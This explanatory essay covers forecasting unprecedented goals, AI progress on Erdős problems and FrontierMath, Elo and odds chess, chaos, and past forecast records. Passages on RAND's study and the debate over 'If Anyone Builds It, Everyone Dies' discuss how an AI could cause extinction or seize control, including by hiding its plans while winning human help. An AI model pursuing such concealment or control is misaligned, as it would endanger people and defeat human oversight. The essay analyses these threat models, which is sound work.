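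The selection of conjectures may also have affected the curve. People may forget old unsolved conjectures, which would make the half-life look too short. They may also forget conjectures solved within a year or two, since problems often become famous by being hard. That would make the half-life look too long and hide early successes that would have shown the rate slowing down. Bergal warns about such distortions and notes that part of the curve is based on few cases.

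### The same 68 problems with different searchers

These rates come from a period when people did nearly all the searching. In August 2026 the mathematician Thomas Bloom, who runs a website of problems posed by Paul Erdős, chose the 68 conjectures that seemed most difficult and interesting from the 652 problems still open there. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) then gave five AI models one attempt at each, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. To succeed, a model had to prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

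OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68 conjectures, and the other four models resolved none. Astra also disproved a third in this run, but the researchers did not count that result because it cost $405. They had not known Astra's prices and had accidentally let it spend too much. With more attempts and larger budgets, Astra's total rose to five, at a cost of over $220,000.

*FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a results page from Epoch AI, the research institute that ran the tests, reports that 17 of the 68 problems had been solved by 29 October. Many of the solutions came from a large set of proofs that OpenAI produced with an unreleased model and published that month.

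| Who searched | Solved out of 68 |
|---|---|
| Each of four other AI models, up to $300 per problem | 0 |
| GPT-6 Astra, up to $300 per problem | 2 (3%) |
| GPT-6 Astra, all attempts | 5 (7%) |
| Anyone, by 29 October 2026 | 17 (25%) |

At the historical rate of 1 in 170 a year, mathematicians would have resolved about 0.1 of these conjectures in three months. The two lists of conjectures differ, but that can hardly explain a gap this large. The old rate measured how often human mathematicians succeeded, and a forecaster who treated it as a property of the problems would have been badly wrong. Davidson's choice between years, researchers and computing raises the same issue, since all three measure how much searching has been done.

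An average can also hide large differences between problems. Astra succeeded in all ten of its attempts across two of the conjectures, in four of ten attempts across three others, and in none of its 172 completed attempts across another 56. Overall it succeeded in 7% of these attempts, but its chance of solving a particular problem was rarely close to 7%. When goals divide this sharply into easy and hard ones, even one failure is strong evidence that the next attempt at the same goal will fail. Davidson would accept a low value of v in this situation.

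The rate also depends on what counts as success. When an OpenAI model settled a well-known Erdős problem about distances between points, the written proof took 18 pages. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the Lean version took 1.2 million lines of code, mainly because it had to include a proof of a deep result that the written version could cite. So a model could find a correct argument for one of the 68 conjectures and still fail the test.

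### Success rates without the failures

Most reports of AI solving open problems omit how many problems the AI tried. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* (January 2026) described a new database of attempts at Erdős problems, which put the success rate at 1% to 2%, with most successes on easier problems. The successes had received far more attention than the failures.

Even when the number of attempts is known, similar percentages can mean different things. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus resolved 9 of 353 Erdős statements (2.5%), according to *Агент Google DeepMind решил 9 открытых математических задач Эрдёша* (2026), a Russian news report. That is close to Astra's 3%, but AlphaProof Nexus was given whatever statements volunteers had already translated into Lean, while Bloom had picked his set for difficulty. Adamczewski and Bloom add that the nine statements came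 from only seven problems, of which four were unambiguously resolved. AlphaProof Nexus also proved 44 of 492 conjectures about number sequences (9%).

The success rate in OpenAI's October release was also about 9%. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) reports that the company's model solved at least 372 of the 4,000 problems it was given, though only 127 of the solutions came with computer-checkable code. Zvi's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) notes that three of the 722 manuscripts have since been withdrawn. OpenAI did not publish which problems the model failed to solve, so a mathematician cannot work out its success rate in a particular field, such as geometry.

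AI systems do much better on problems that are known to have short solutions. First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research mathematics, gave five systems ten problems that mathematicians had already solved in at most 12 pages but had kept private. Astra solved seven for $36. A system that used Astra more extensively solved nine for $1,888, and one built on a freely available model spent about $2,000 and solved none. These problems were probably easier than Bloom's, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of knowing that a short solution exists.

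### Can an unprecedented goal have a base rate?

The main objection to these estimates is that an unprecedented goal has no proper reference class. AGI can be described as a hard problem in computer science, an aim of a well-funded field, or a technology that might transform society. Each description puts it in a different class, and the data don't show which is right. Davidson's most relevant class alone allows values of f from 1/3000 to 1/50, which give estimates for 2036 from 0.5% to 12%. A critic can reasonably say that the answer comes from the forecaster's choice of class and that the formula only makes it look precise.

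The usual reply is that people who refuse to choose a reference class are still using one implicitly. Suppose someone dismisses reference classes and says that the chance of AGI between 2020 and 2036 was 1%. Working backwards through the formula gives f of about 1/1,520, which is like believing in 1956 that it would take about 1,500 years to have an even chance of success. She can then ask which past research projects were that hard, and whether she has any reason to think AGI is another.

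The reply works against people who give a number, or who act as if the chance were negligible, but it does not show that their number came from a reference class. Someone may think a goal unlikely because she knows of a particular obstacle, such as a proof that every technique people have tried must fail, which can outweigh any base rate. But if her only reason is that nobody has done it yet, her evidence is weak. Under the formula with f = 1/300, 64 years of failure lower the chance of success in the next year only from 0.33% to 0.27%.

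## Expecting an agent to succeed without knowing what it will do

A forecaster who has no good base rate for a goal may still know a lot about whoever is trying to reach it. Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that such knowledge can justify a confident forecast even if the forecaster can't predict the method. He imagined watching the former world champion Garry Kasparov play an ordinary chess grandmaster, Mr G. Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell them apart by their moves. In any position, he can only guess the move that he thinks is best, so his guess is the same for both players, but he still expects Kasparov to win.

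His other example is a friend who drives him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. He can't predict a single turn, but he is confident they will arrive, and would be just as confident if they had set out from a different house. He only needs to know that his friend wants him to catch the flight, can plan a journey and knows the city.

People can make the same kind of forecast about simple devices. A thermostat set to 20°C keeps a room at about 20°C, although nobody can say when it will switch the heating on, because that depends on the weather and how many people are in the room.

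### The same guesses about moves, but different forecasts

Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in an online reference work on AI safety, describes being unsure what a more capable agent will do but confident of the result. It names this state of mind after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge. An editor once told Vinge that neither he nor anyone else could write a story about a superhumanly intelligent hero.

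A judge who is less capable than an agent can't always predict what it will do. Anyone who could always predict the moves of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Kasparov in 1997, could play just as well by making those moves. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* limits this claim to domains too complicated for perfect play. A reader commenting on the page adds that anyone with enough time could predict Deep Blue's moves by working through its calculations on paper. The principle therefore also assumes that the judge has limited time.

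Guesses about a chess program's next move are not enough to forecast how well it will play. In each position, a judge gives a probability to every move Deep Blue might make, and an imaginary program called RandomBlue picks a move at random using those probabilities. Her guesses about the next move are equally good for both programs, but she expects a much easier game against RandomBlue. If Deep Blue makes a move she thought unlikely, she concludes that it has probably found something she missed, but if RandomBlue does, she concludes that it has probably blundered.

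Suppose a game has ten critical positions, each with five plausible moves, and only one of the five avoids losing. The judge cannot tell which, so she gives each move a 20% chance. If Deep Blue finds the right move every time, it survives all ten positions. RandomBlue, which picks its moves at random using the judge's probabilities, has a 0.2¹⁰ chance of surviving them, or about one in ten million. The judge's probabilities leave out the fact that Deep Blue chooses its moves for their consequences.

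### How much stronger a player has to be

Chess players have a formula for the second half of Vingean uncertainty, the confidence in the result. Under the Elo rating system, a player rated D points above an opponent has an expected score per game of:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

The chess program Stockfish 14 had an estimated rating of about 3,550, which is 800 points more than a grandmaster rated 2,750. Counting a win as 1 and a draw as half, its expected score against that grandmaster is 1/(1 + 0.01), or about 0.99. The expected score would be 0.91 with a gap of 400 points and 0.76 with a gap of 200.

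The ratings depend only on past results, so someone who doesn't know how the pieces move can use the formula to take an outside view of the players. The formula becomes less reliable when the rating gap is much larger than any that people have tested. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal gives an estimated 1 in 1.3 million chance of beating Stockfish in a single game, which corresponds to a gap of about 2,450 points. titotal thinks the real chance is much lower, roughly the chance of stumbling on a bug in the program.

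### Domains with too many options to survey

The judge's difficulty in predicting moves also depends on the domain. A domain is rich, according to *Rich domain*, to the extent that it meets two conditions:

- It has too many possible strategies, and they are too irregular, for the judge to search through for the best ones.
- What she knows about how the domain works doesn't let her easily rule out a given event or goal.

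The page orders examples by richness, from noughts and crosses through chess and Go to the human brain, the internet and the real world. Arbital's *Almost all real-world domains are rich* adds that even chess is richer in a real room than as an abstract game, because a player could annoy the opponent, bribe the referee or move a piece while nobody is looking.

An agent is cognitively uncontainable if the judge cannot hold all of its possible strategies in her mind. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* notes that such an agent need not be more capable than the judge. A program that searches among options people rarely consider may surprise them and still perform worse than they do. An agent is strongly uncontainable if it knows facts that the judge doesn't and can use them in strategies she would not recognise as good even if she saw them. People in the 11th century could have understood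 cooling a house with river water, but they would not have recognised a sketch of an air conditioner as a way to do it.

### Four premises

To apply Yudkowsky's reasoning about Kasparov to another agent, a judge needs four premises:

1. She knows what the agent is trying to achieve.
2. The agent has a record of success in this domain.
3. The domain has more options than she can survey.
4. At least one of those options would succeed.

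The third premise explains why she cannot predict the moves, but her confidence in his success has to come from the other three. If Kasparov is playing a child he wants to encourage, for example, the first premise is false and his rating is a poor guide to the result.

In noughts and crosses, the third and fourth premises both fail. Most people learn as children how to force a draw, so even a perfect player could only draw against them. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) contrasts this with chess, where the best programs have been better than the best people since 1997. Extra ability helps only in chess because people are far from perfect at it but already play noughts and crosses almost perfectly.

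### Chess with pieces removed

Chess players can test how far ability makes up for a worse starting position by playing at odds, where the stronger side starts with a piece missing. *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (Leela Chess Zero, 2025) reports 31 games played in November 2025 between the chess program Leela, which started each game without one of its rooks, and 17 players, including two international masters. The players were offered prize money for wins and draws. Leela won 18 games, drew 8 and lost 5. For decades, people had assumed that a master with an extra rook would beat any computer in a slow game.

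The grandmaster Larry Kaufman runs versions of the chess engine Leela on his home computers that are made for odds games, in which Leela starts at a material disadvantage. He has also tested them in blitz, where each side has only a few minutes. The forum thread *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!* (2025) describes a May 2025 match in which Leela played without one of its knights against Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players. Nakamura won the first of the 16 games but lost the match badly. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a prize contest with a larger handicap, in which Leela started without its queen and its opponents started without a knight. Of the several grandmasters who tried for the prize, only Jeffery Xiong won more games than he lost.

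| Leela's handicap | Opponents | Time for each opponent | Leela's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | Nakamura | 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | 14–2 |
| Rook | Grandmasters in the world's top 50 | Mostly the same | 44.5–14.5 |
| Queen for knight | Xiong | 3 minutes, plus 1 second a move | 14–20 |
| Rook | Players in Jerusalem, average rating 2,166 | 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | 22–9 |

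Even people who know the game extremely well can misjudge these handicaps. Kaufman writes in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* that Nakamura expected an extra rook to help him much more than an extra knight had, and was surprised to lose that match too, by 9.5 to 4.5.

The fourth premise should also specify that some option would succeed against the opponent the agent actually faces. A player who starts a rook down would almost certainly lose against perfect play, so in that sense Leela has no winning option. It wins because its opponents make mistakes. In Jerusalem, nobody won at rook odds with an accuracy below 97%, as measured by another program, and some people lost with 90% to 92%.

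Opponents make fewer mistakes when they have more time. The Leela Chess Zero project estimates that when Leela starts without a rook, strong players gain about 600 rating points from having 90 minutes instead of three. In slow games, it estimates that Leela is evenly matched with a player rated about 2,400 when it starts without a rook, and about 2,600 when it starts without a knight. If Leela without a handicap is about as strong as Stockfish 14, starting without a rook lowers its strength by more than 1,000 points. Ability can make up for a handicap, but how much ability is needed depends on the conditions, and people learned the amount only by playing the games.

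The record of success also has to match the task closely. Leela was already superhuman at ordinary chess, but its developers got better results in odds games after training a special network on odds positions, as Leela Chess Zero's *Fine tuning Lc0 network for odds games* (2024) describes. The grandmaster Sadler explains that in odds games, playing the best moves matters much less than creating and maintaining tension, even if this means giving away more pawns.

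A judge can also be wrong about Leela's goal. The program plays as if its opponent were good enough to score half the points at the given odds, so it often allows an early draw when a game starts badly. Weaker players accept these draws, while stronger ones play on and often lose. A judge who assumed that Leela always played to win would be too confident that it would beat weaker players.

### Goals that no option would reach

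A chess program left with only its king cannot win, however capable it is, because a lone king cannot give checkmate. The forum post *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* favors AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess, over all the world's grandmasters working together on one move a day, but concludes that "superintelligence is not omnipotence".

The weaker player is sometimes the better judge of whether a winning option exists. *Generalisation isn't actually that important* shows a blocked chess position in which White has extra pieces that can't accomplish anything. A person can see that Black will draw by moving the king back and forth. Stockfish rates the position as clearly winning for White until its search reaches a draw under the rules.

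Greater ability cannot raise the chance of success above the chance that a working method exists. Ana and Ben, the two forecasters introduced earlier, both put the overall chance of success at 12%, but Ana thought there was an 80% chance that a method existed within the available resources, while Ben thought 40%. If an agent that was certain to find and carry out any existing method took over the search, Ana's estimate would rise to 80% and Ben's only to 40%, even though they agreed about how capable the agent was.

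### From games to the open world

Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* suggests that a superhuman AI could overcome a large material disadvantage outside games, much as a superhuman Go player could give the world's best player a two-stone start and still win. One of its examples is an AI that could "eat the stock market in a month starting from $1000".

An obvious objection is that the second premise is missing for stock markets. By December 2025, people had played more than a million games against Leela at odds, but nobody has a comparable record of superhuman agents taking over stock markets. Chess also has fixed rules, complete information and a clear result after each game, which help players improve. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (Sotala, 2016) reviews research on human expertise which found that people develop reliable intuitions only in domains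 with stable regularities and quick, clear feedback. In that research, chess masters and weather forecasters perform well, while stockbrokers and intelligence analysts perform badly.

Arbital replies that the open world offers an agent more options than a game does, and so more ways to use its ability. This is a reason to doubt anyone who claims to have ruled out success, but a much weaker reason to expect success, because a domain can contain an enormous number of options and still have none that work.

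The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argue that intelligence matters less as the time horizon gets longer, since detailed prediction becomes impossible and everyone has to rely on rules of thumb. They cite Swedish data in which doctors, lawyers and economists had higher cognitive abilities than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives. On this view, people using narrower AI tools might be able to compete with a much more intelligent system. AI Impacts accepts that the advantage of greater intelligence may be smaller than people expect, but doubts that it is close to zero. Chief executives also need skills such as charm, which could explain the Swedish data even if more intelligence would still be useful.

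### Twelve bounces of a pinball

Chaos sets a firmer limit because it prevents even a perfect reasoner from making some predictions. AI Impacts works through a simplified game of pinball, in which a ball bounces between three round disks on a flat, frictionless board. The disks each have radius R = 2 cm and are L = 5 cm apart.

Suppose the ball is off target by a tiny distance e. It hits the curved edge of the disk at a point where the surface faces a slightly different way, by an angle of at least e/R. Bouncing doubles this error in direction, and by the time the ball has travelled to the next disk it is off target by at least:

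2 × L × e/R = 5e

The error therefore grows at least fivefold with each bounce. If it starts at the width of an atom, about 10⁻¹⁰ metres, then after 12 bounces it is:

5¹² × 10⁻¹⁰ metres ≈ 2.4 cm

This is more than the radius of a disk, so a ball aimed at the middle of the next disk could miss it. Better equipment hardly helps. Someone who can place the ball to within a thousandth of a millimetre can predict its path for only seven bounces, and placing it ten thousand times more precisely adds only five more. Quantum mechanics prevents anyone from doing much better.

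Some people are nevertheless much better at pinball than others. Good players catch the ball on a flipper and aim it at a ramp that scores points and brings it back. This keeps the ball away from the parts of the table where its path is chaotic, so they can control the result without predicting a long series of bounces. A thermostat likewise keeps a room warm without predicting the weather, by responding to temperature changes as they happen.

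Chaos rules out some ways of reaching a goal without ruling out the goal itself. AI Impacts gives the example of an AI that tries to cause a catastrophe by saying something to one person and setting off a long chain of events. No agent could carry out that plan, because something along the chain would be unpredictable. A plan that lets the agent observe what happens and adjust doesn't face the same limit.

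The machine learning researcher Neil Lawrence made a broader version of the objection. He argued that uncertainty grows so quickly further into the future that extra computing power soon stops helping, and that this limits how intelligent anything can be. Sotala replies that even if prediction has a limit, people may be far from it. In a forecasting tournament he describes, the best amateurs predicted events 300 days ahead more accurately than the other participants predicted events 100 days ahead.

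### Locks and experiments

In some problems, failed attempts reveal nothing about where the solution lies. Arbital describes a problem in which no feasible computation can find the one best solution and all the other options score the same. It says an advanced agent might do no better on this problem than a person. Maisy's lock is similar if a wrong number gives no hint of how close it was to the right one. A genius dialing numbers at random would do no better than anyone else, so greater ability would help only with other ways into the safe.

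For other problems, the information doesn't exist until somebody does an experiment. In 2008 Yudkowsky suggested that a superintelligent AI could use existing knowledge to design molecular machines and have laboratories make the parts, without a long programme of research first. Critics argue that nobody has measured how such molecules behave, and that reasoning from other data can't replace those measurements. The 2006 National Research Council committee had a similar concern about Drexler's designs.

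Defenders answer that a better reasoner would learn more from existing data, as astronomers learned what the Sun is made of without collecting a sample. It would also need only one design that works, so it could stick to molecules whose behaviour is easy to predict. Both sides cite proteins. AI systems can now predict the shapes of proteins, a task that once seemed to need laboratory work, but proteins consist of a few standard parts, and a protein's shape doesn't fully reveal what it does.

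Suppose a project would take human researchers 60 months, with 40 spent thinking and 20 spent on one-month experiments that must be done in sequence. An AI that thinks 100 times faster would finish in 20.4 months, only about three times as fast. If it also reasoned well enough to need just two of the experiments, it would finish in 2.4 months. More thinking speed soon makes little difference, so the dispute is about how many experiments a better reasoner could skip or run at the same time. Nobody has measured this for molecular machines.

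### "Tell me how it would do it"

When people claim that a superhuman AI could do something nobody knows how to do, sceptics often ask how. They have good reason to, because the claim is hard to check without a proposed method whose steps a chemist or an engineer can examine. The answer that the AI would think of something could be given for any goal, even an impossible one such as building a perpetual motion machine. People who want to prevent an outcome also need some idea of what to guard against.

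The case against demanding a route is that the judge shouldn't expect to have one. Yudkowsky couldn't have said how Kasparov would beat Mr G, but that was no reason to bet on Mr G. A person's failure to find a route is weak evidence that a much better searcher would also fail. Any list she writes will also leave out the catch-all of routes she hasn't thought of, which for a strongly uncontainable agent includes routes she wouldn't understand.

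Which side is right depends largely on the second premise. Someone who demands to know Kasparov's moves can look at his results instead. But when an agent has no record at the task, or doesn't exist yet, a mechanism is one of the few kinds of evidence a sceptic can ask for. A route that holds up when experts check it would be strong evidence, as Tsiolkovsky's calculations were for spaceflight.

### RAND's three scenarios

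In 2025 RAND, an American research institute known for its work on nuclear strategy, published a report that took the demand seriously. Michael Vermeer, the scientist who proposed the project, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. His team tried to disprove the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively a threat to human survival. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to.

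They examined nuclear war, disease and climate change. They concluded that a nuclear war would probably leave survivors, even if an AI launched every warhead. They considered disease a plausible threat, but a pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive. To kill the rest, an AI would have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. Ordinary global warming would not cause extinction, though much more powerful greenhouse gases could make the planet uninhabitable.

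The team also decided that an AI would need four things: the aim of causing extinction, control of the relevant physical systems, the ability to win people's help while hiding its plans, and the ability to keep going without people. Vermeer says that extinction would be very hard for an AI to cause but that the idea is not absurd. He opposes halting AI development on these grounds.

The Existential Risk Observatory, a campaign group, objected in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* that RAND's report gave no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to three methods. RAND had tried to predict what something far more intelligent would do, which the group called "not exactly a confidence-inspiring methodology". This is a fair criticism of any claim that extinction is nearly impossible. It does not affect the report's positive findings, such as that disease is a plausible threat,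 because those do not depend on the list of methods being complete.

The group's other objection is that an AI would only need to take control, after which it could cause extinction at any time. It points out that the Netherlands, a country of nine million people, surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed 1,150, about 0.01% of the population. One commenter replied that RAND had deliberately restricted its question to extinction. The two sides were partly judging different goals, and evidence that one is hard to achieve is only weak evidence about the other. Another commenter told the Observatory that it "could have done with a concrete example".

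### The debate over *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Yudkowsky and Soares argued at length that superintelligent AI would lead to catastrophe in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025. Many reviewers wanted more evidence. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* called the argument "a daisy chain of thought experiments", and *Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, called it "completely abstract".

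Yet one of the book's three parts is a concrete scenario in which everyone dies, according to Transformer's *Book Review*. The Spectator's *The end is nigh* described that part as science fiction. Advocates therefore risk criticism whether or not they give an example, since readers who see one may judge the whole claim by how plausible that example is. Critch and Tsimerman (2025) gave examples anyway in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, hoping to build public support for prevention.

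Yudkowsky's record is another point of dispute. The Guardian's *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* (2025) recalls that he once said nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010". The reviewer adds that someone can be "overconfident, inconsistent, a serial doom-monger, and still be right". The failed forecast is a reason to give his confidence less weight, but it doesn't show which premise of the present argument is false. No record of past catastrophes can settle the matter either, and Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) says there is no scientific way to determine the odds.

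Collier, who worries about superintelligent AI herself, makes a more specific criticism in *More Was Possible*. She asks why the book expects a single system to pull so far ahead of everything else, not what moves the AI would make. The book says that "Humanity only gets one shot at the real test", which she thinks makes sense only if AI jumps suddenly from subhuman to superhuman ability. If it improves gradually, people can learn from weaker systems first, and several competing AIs may keep one another in check. She says the book hardly defends the idea of a sudden jump, and calls its thesis "selectively permeable to evidence". Yudkowsky replied to an earlier version of her essay that his arguments do not depend on a sudden jump.

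They disagree about something like the rating gap in the Elo formula. A gap of 800 points makes the result of a chess game nearly certain, but a gap of 100 gives the stronger side an expected score of only 0.64. Nobody has a rating scale for conflicts outside games. A forecaster can still look for evidence about how far ahead the leading AI system is likely to be, and whether its rivals would help people against it, without knowing what specific actions any of them would take.

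## How these judgements have fared in forecasts of AI capabilities

Nobody can score a forecast about superintelligence until such a system exists or the forecast's deadline passes, but many forecasts about less capable AI can already be checked. People made some of these when no system could do the task and nobody had shown how to build one that could. Some were far too cautious and others far too optimistic.

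### Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports how 169 people did in a tournament that began in 2022. Some were subject experts, and others were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. One question was when an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for secondary school students. No system was close to a medal at the time. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced that their systems had solved five of the six problems, enough for gold.

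The participants also forecast AI scores on three benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions. The table shows the probabilities they gave to the scores that AI systems later achieved.

| What AI systems achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Gold at the Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| The score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| The score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
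| The score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |

One success doesn't refute a forecast of 2.3%, because about one in 43 such events should happen. Four surprises in the same direction are harder to dismiss. If the results were independent, the whole set would be about 65 times as likely under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. But all four resulted from better language models, so they are closer to one surprise than to four.

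The same people were too optimistic about climate technology, so they were not simply sceptical about new technology. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to remove at least thirty times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually removed.

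Across the 38 questions with known answers, individual forecasters were no more accurate than two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other continuing the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the choice of questions, many of which were about rare events or slow-moving quantities. It also found no clear link between people's accuracy and their views on the risk of human extinction, so these scores are little help in deciding whom to believe about superintelligence.

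### Five problems out of fifteen

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel of experts and superforecasters. In late 2025 it asked them about the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of competitive programming problems. *LiveCodeBench Pro*, the paper that introduced the benchmark earlier that year, reported that the best model solved none of the hard problems without external tools. The median expert predicted a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had scored 33% by the time the institute published the forecasts.

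A reader's comment on that article makes the jump look smaller. The set had only 15 problems, so 14% is about two problems and 33% is five. The four best earlier models had solved one each, but together they had solved three different problems. GPT-5.2 therefore added two to the number of problems that at least one model had solved. The median forecast for 2030 was still too low, because it was for the highest score reached by then, which was already 33% and could not fall. A quarter of the superforecasters had predicted at least 60% by 2030, so the jump surprised them less.

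*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports a forecast about a much harder goal. The median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve one of the Clay Mathematics Institute's million-dollar Millennium Prize Problems, or substantially help someone else to solve one. That is equivalent to a constant chance of about 6% a year for fifteen years. If the AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis from November 2026 stands, the goal was met about fourteen years before the deadline, probably earlier than most of the panel expected. But a 60% chance by 2040 allows for an early success, so this forecast is a much smaller error than the superforecasters' 2.3%.

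### What mathematicians expected FrontierMath to resist

Epoch AI designed the benchmark FrontierMath so that AI would not quickly master it. More than sixty mathematicians wrote problems for it, and when Epoch released the first three tiers in November 2024, the leading models solved fewer than 2%. The Fields Medallist Terence Tao called the problems he saw "extremely challenging", as Live Science's *Mathematicians devised novel problems to challenge advanced AIs' reasoning skills* reports. He expected that AI would be unable to solve the hardest ones for several years.

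Epoch added a harder tier, Tier 4, in July 2025. Professors and postdoctoral researchers each spent weeks on a small research project and turned the result into a question whose answer a computer could check. Participants told Research in Poland (2025) that no mathematician could solve all fifty problems. The best model scored about 5%, and Epoch warned on its page of sample problems that AI might not solve some of them for decades.

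Fourteen months later Epoch declared Tier 4 saturated, meaning that it had become so easy that it could no longer distinguish the best models. 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, which matches 40 correct answers on the 41 current problems that Epoch keeps private. Astra also solved the only problem that no AI had solved before. The problem's author, Jay Pantone, said that earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts, whereas Astra's solution was close to his own.

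People who forecast the score only months ahead were also too cautious. In February 2026, traders on Manifold's play-money market *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score by Dec 31, 2026?* gave a 4% chance to a score of 90% or more, and the figure was still 4% in May. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports a score of 38% for a model that was available by March. By May, then, the traders could see that the best score had risen from 5% in July to 38% in March, or about four points a month. At that rate it would reach about 75% in December. The traders thought a score between 60% and 80% most likely, which roughly matches that trend, but progress sped up.

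Part of the jump may have come from corrections to the test. In June 2026 Epoch corrected 12 of the Tier 4 problems and removed 7, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. On the old version, a model could have lost the point for a faulty problem it had solved correctly. The traders could not have known how many problems were faulty, although the market's rules said that an updated version would count.

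Another possible explanation is that OpenAI had an unfair advantage. It paid for FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems then in use, and their solutions. But GPT-5.4 Pro scored 25% on the problems OpenAI could see and 55% on those it couldn't, the reverse of what cheating would produce. The difference was not statistically significant, and the result doesn't rule out an advantage for later models.

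Solving Tier 4 also differs from doing research, since a model only has to submit a correct answer, not prove it. When Adamczewski and Bloom required complete proofs of open conjectures, Astra produced them for only two of 68 within the budget. Tao's forecast was about the test, though, and he underestimated how well AI would do on it. Epoch revised its own outlook sooner. In January 2026, its researchers wrote in *FrontierMath: Open Problems* that AI would probably soon solve problems that no human had solved. By July, AI had made significant contributions to research mathematics on its own, according to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath: Open Problems*.

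### A survey with errors in both directions

Around the start of 2025, the website AI Digest asked 421 people to forecast AI progress that year. Most had some experience in AI, and half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median forecasts with the results.

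| Question | Level when people forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, first three tiers | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in real software) | 55%, then 72% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
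| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

Two of the benchmarks have two starting levels because OpenAI announced a much better model, o3, while the survey was open. People who answered before the announcement had less information than those who answered after it.

The revenue error is the most surprising, because the respondents were unusually optimistic about AI. Part of the error came from an out-of-date starting figure. Epoch AI estimates that revenue was actually about $6.4 billion at the end of 2024. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, which from that base gives at most $19.2 billion, but it grew almost fivefold.

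People who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted benchmark scores about as well as those who expected it later. Someone can expect scores to rise quickly and still think human-level AI is far off if they doubt that the benchmarks measure what matters.

### Forecasts that ran ahead of events

Forecasts about driverless cars are the best-known case of excessive optimism. In 2016 John Zimmer, president of the ride-hailing company Lyft, predicted that self-driving cars would provide most of its rides within five years. Five years later, human drivers still provided nearly all of them, and Lyft had sold its self-driving division. Elon Musk also said in 2016 that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, but it did not.

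Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and later expanded to other cities. So a method existed, but the optimists were wrong about how soon companies could make it safe and cheap enough to use widely. The optimists were also promoting their own companies, like the developers who underestimate the cost of a railway. People remember these forecasts because they failed, and nobody has a full list of what engineers expected at the time.

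*AI 2027*, published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, is a scenario in which companies automate AI research and build superintelligence by the end of 2027. The project later graded the scenario's predictions for 2025 and estimated that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, a year of the scenario would take about eighteen months. For example, the scenario predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the middle of 2025, when the best actual score was about 75%.

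Some of the gap arose because the AI Futures Project had assumed that AI was already speeding up programmers in early 2025, before METR's trial found that it slowed experienced ones down. In replies to readers, the project said that it had overestimated the speed-up, and that AI reached roughly the assumed level only late in the year. It argued that the grade may therefore be too harsh, because there was real progress during 2025 from a lower starting point. A forecaster who misjudges the starting point can predict events months too early even if she gets the rate of change right.

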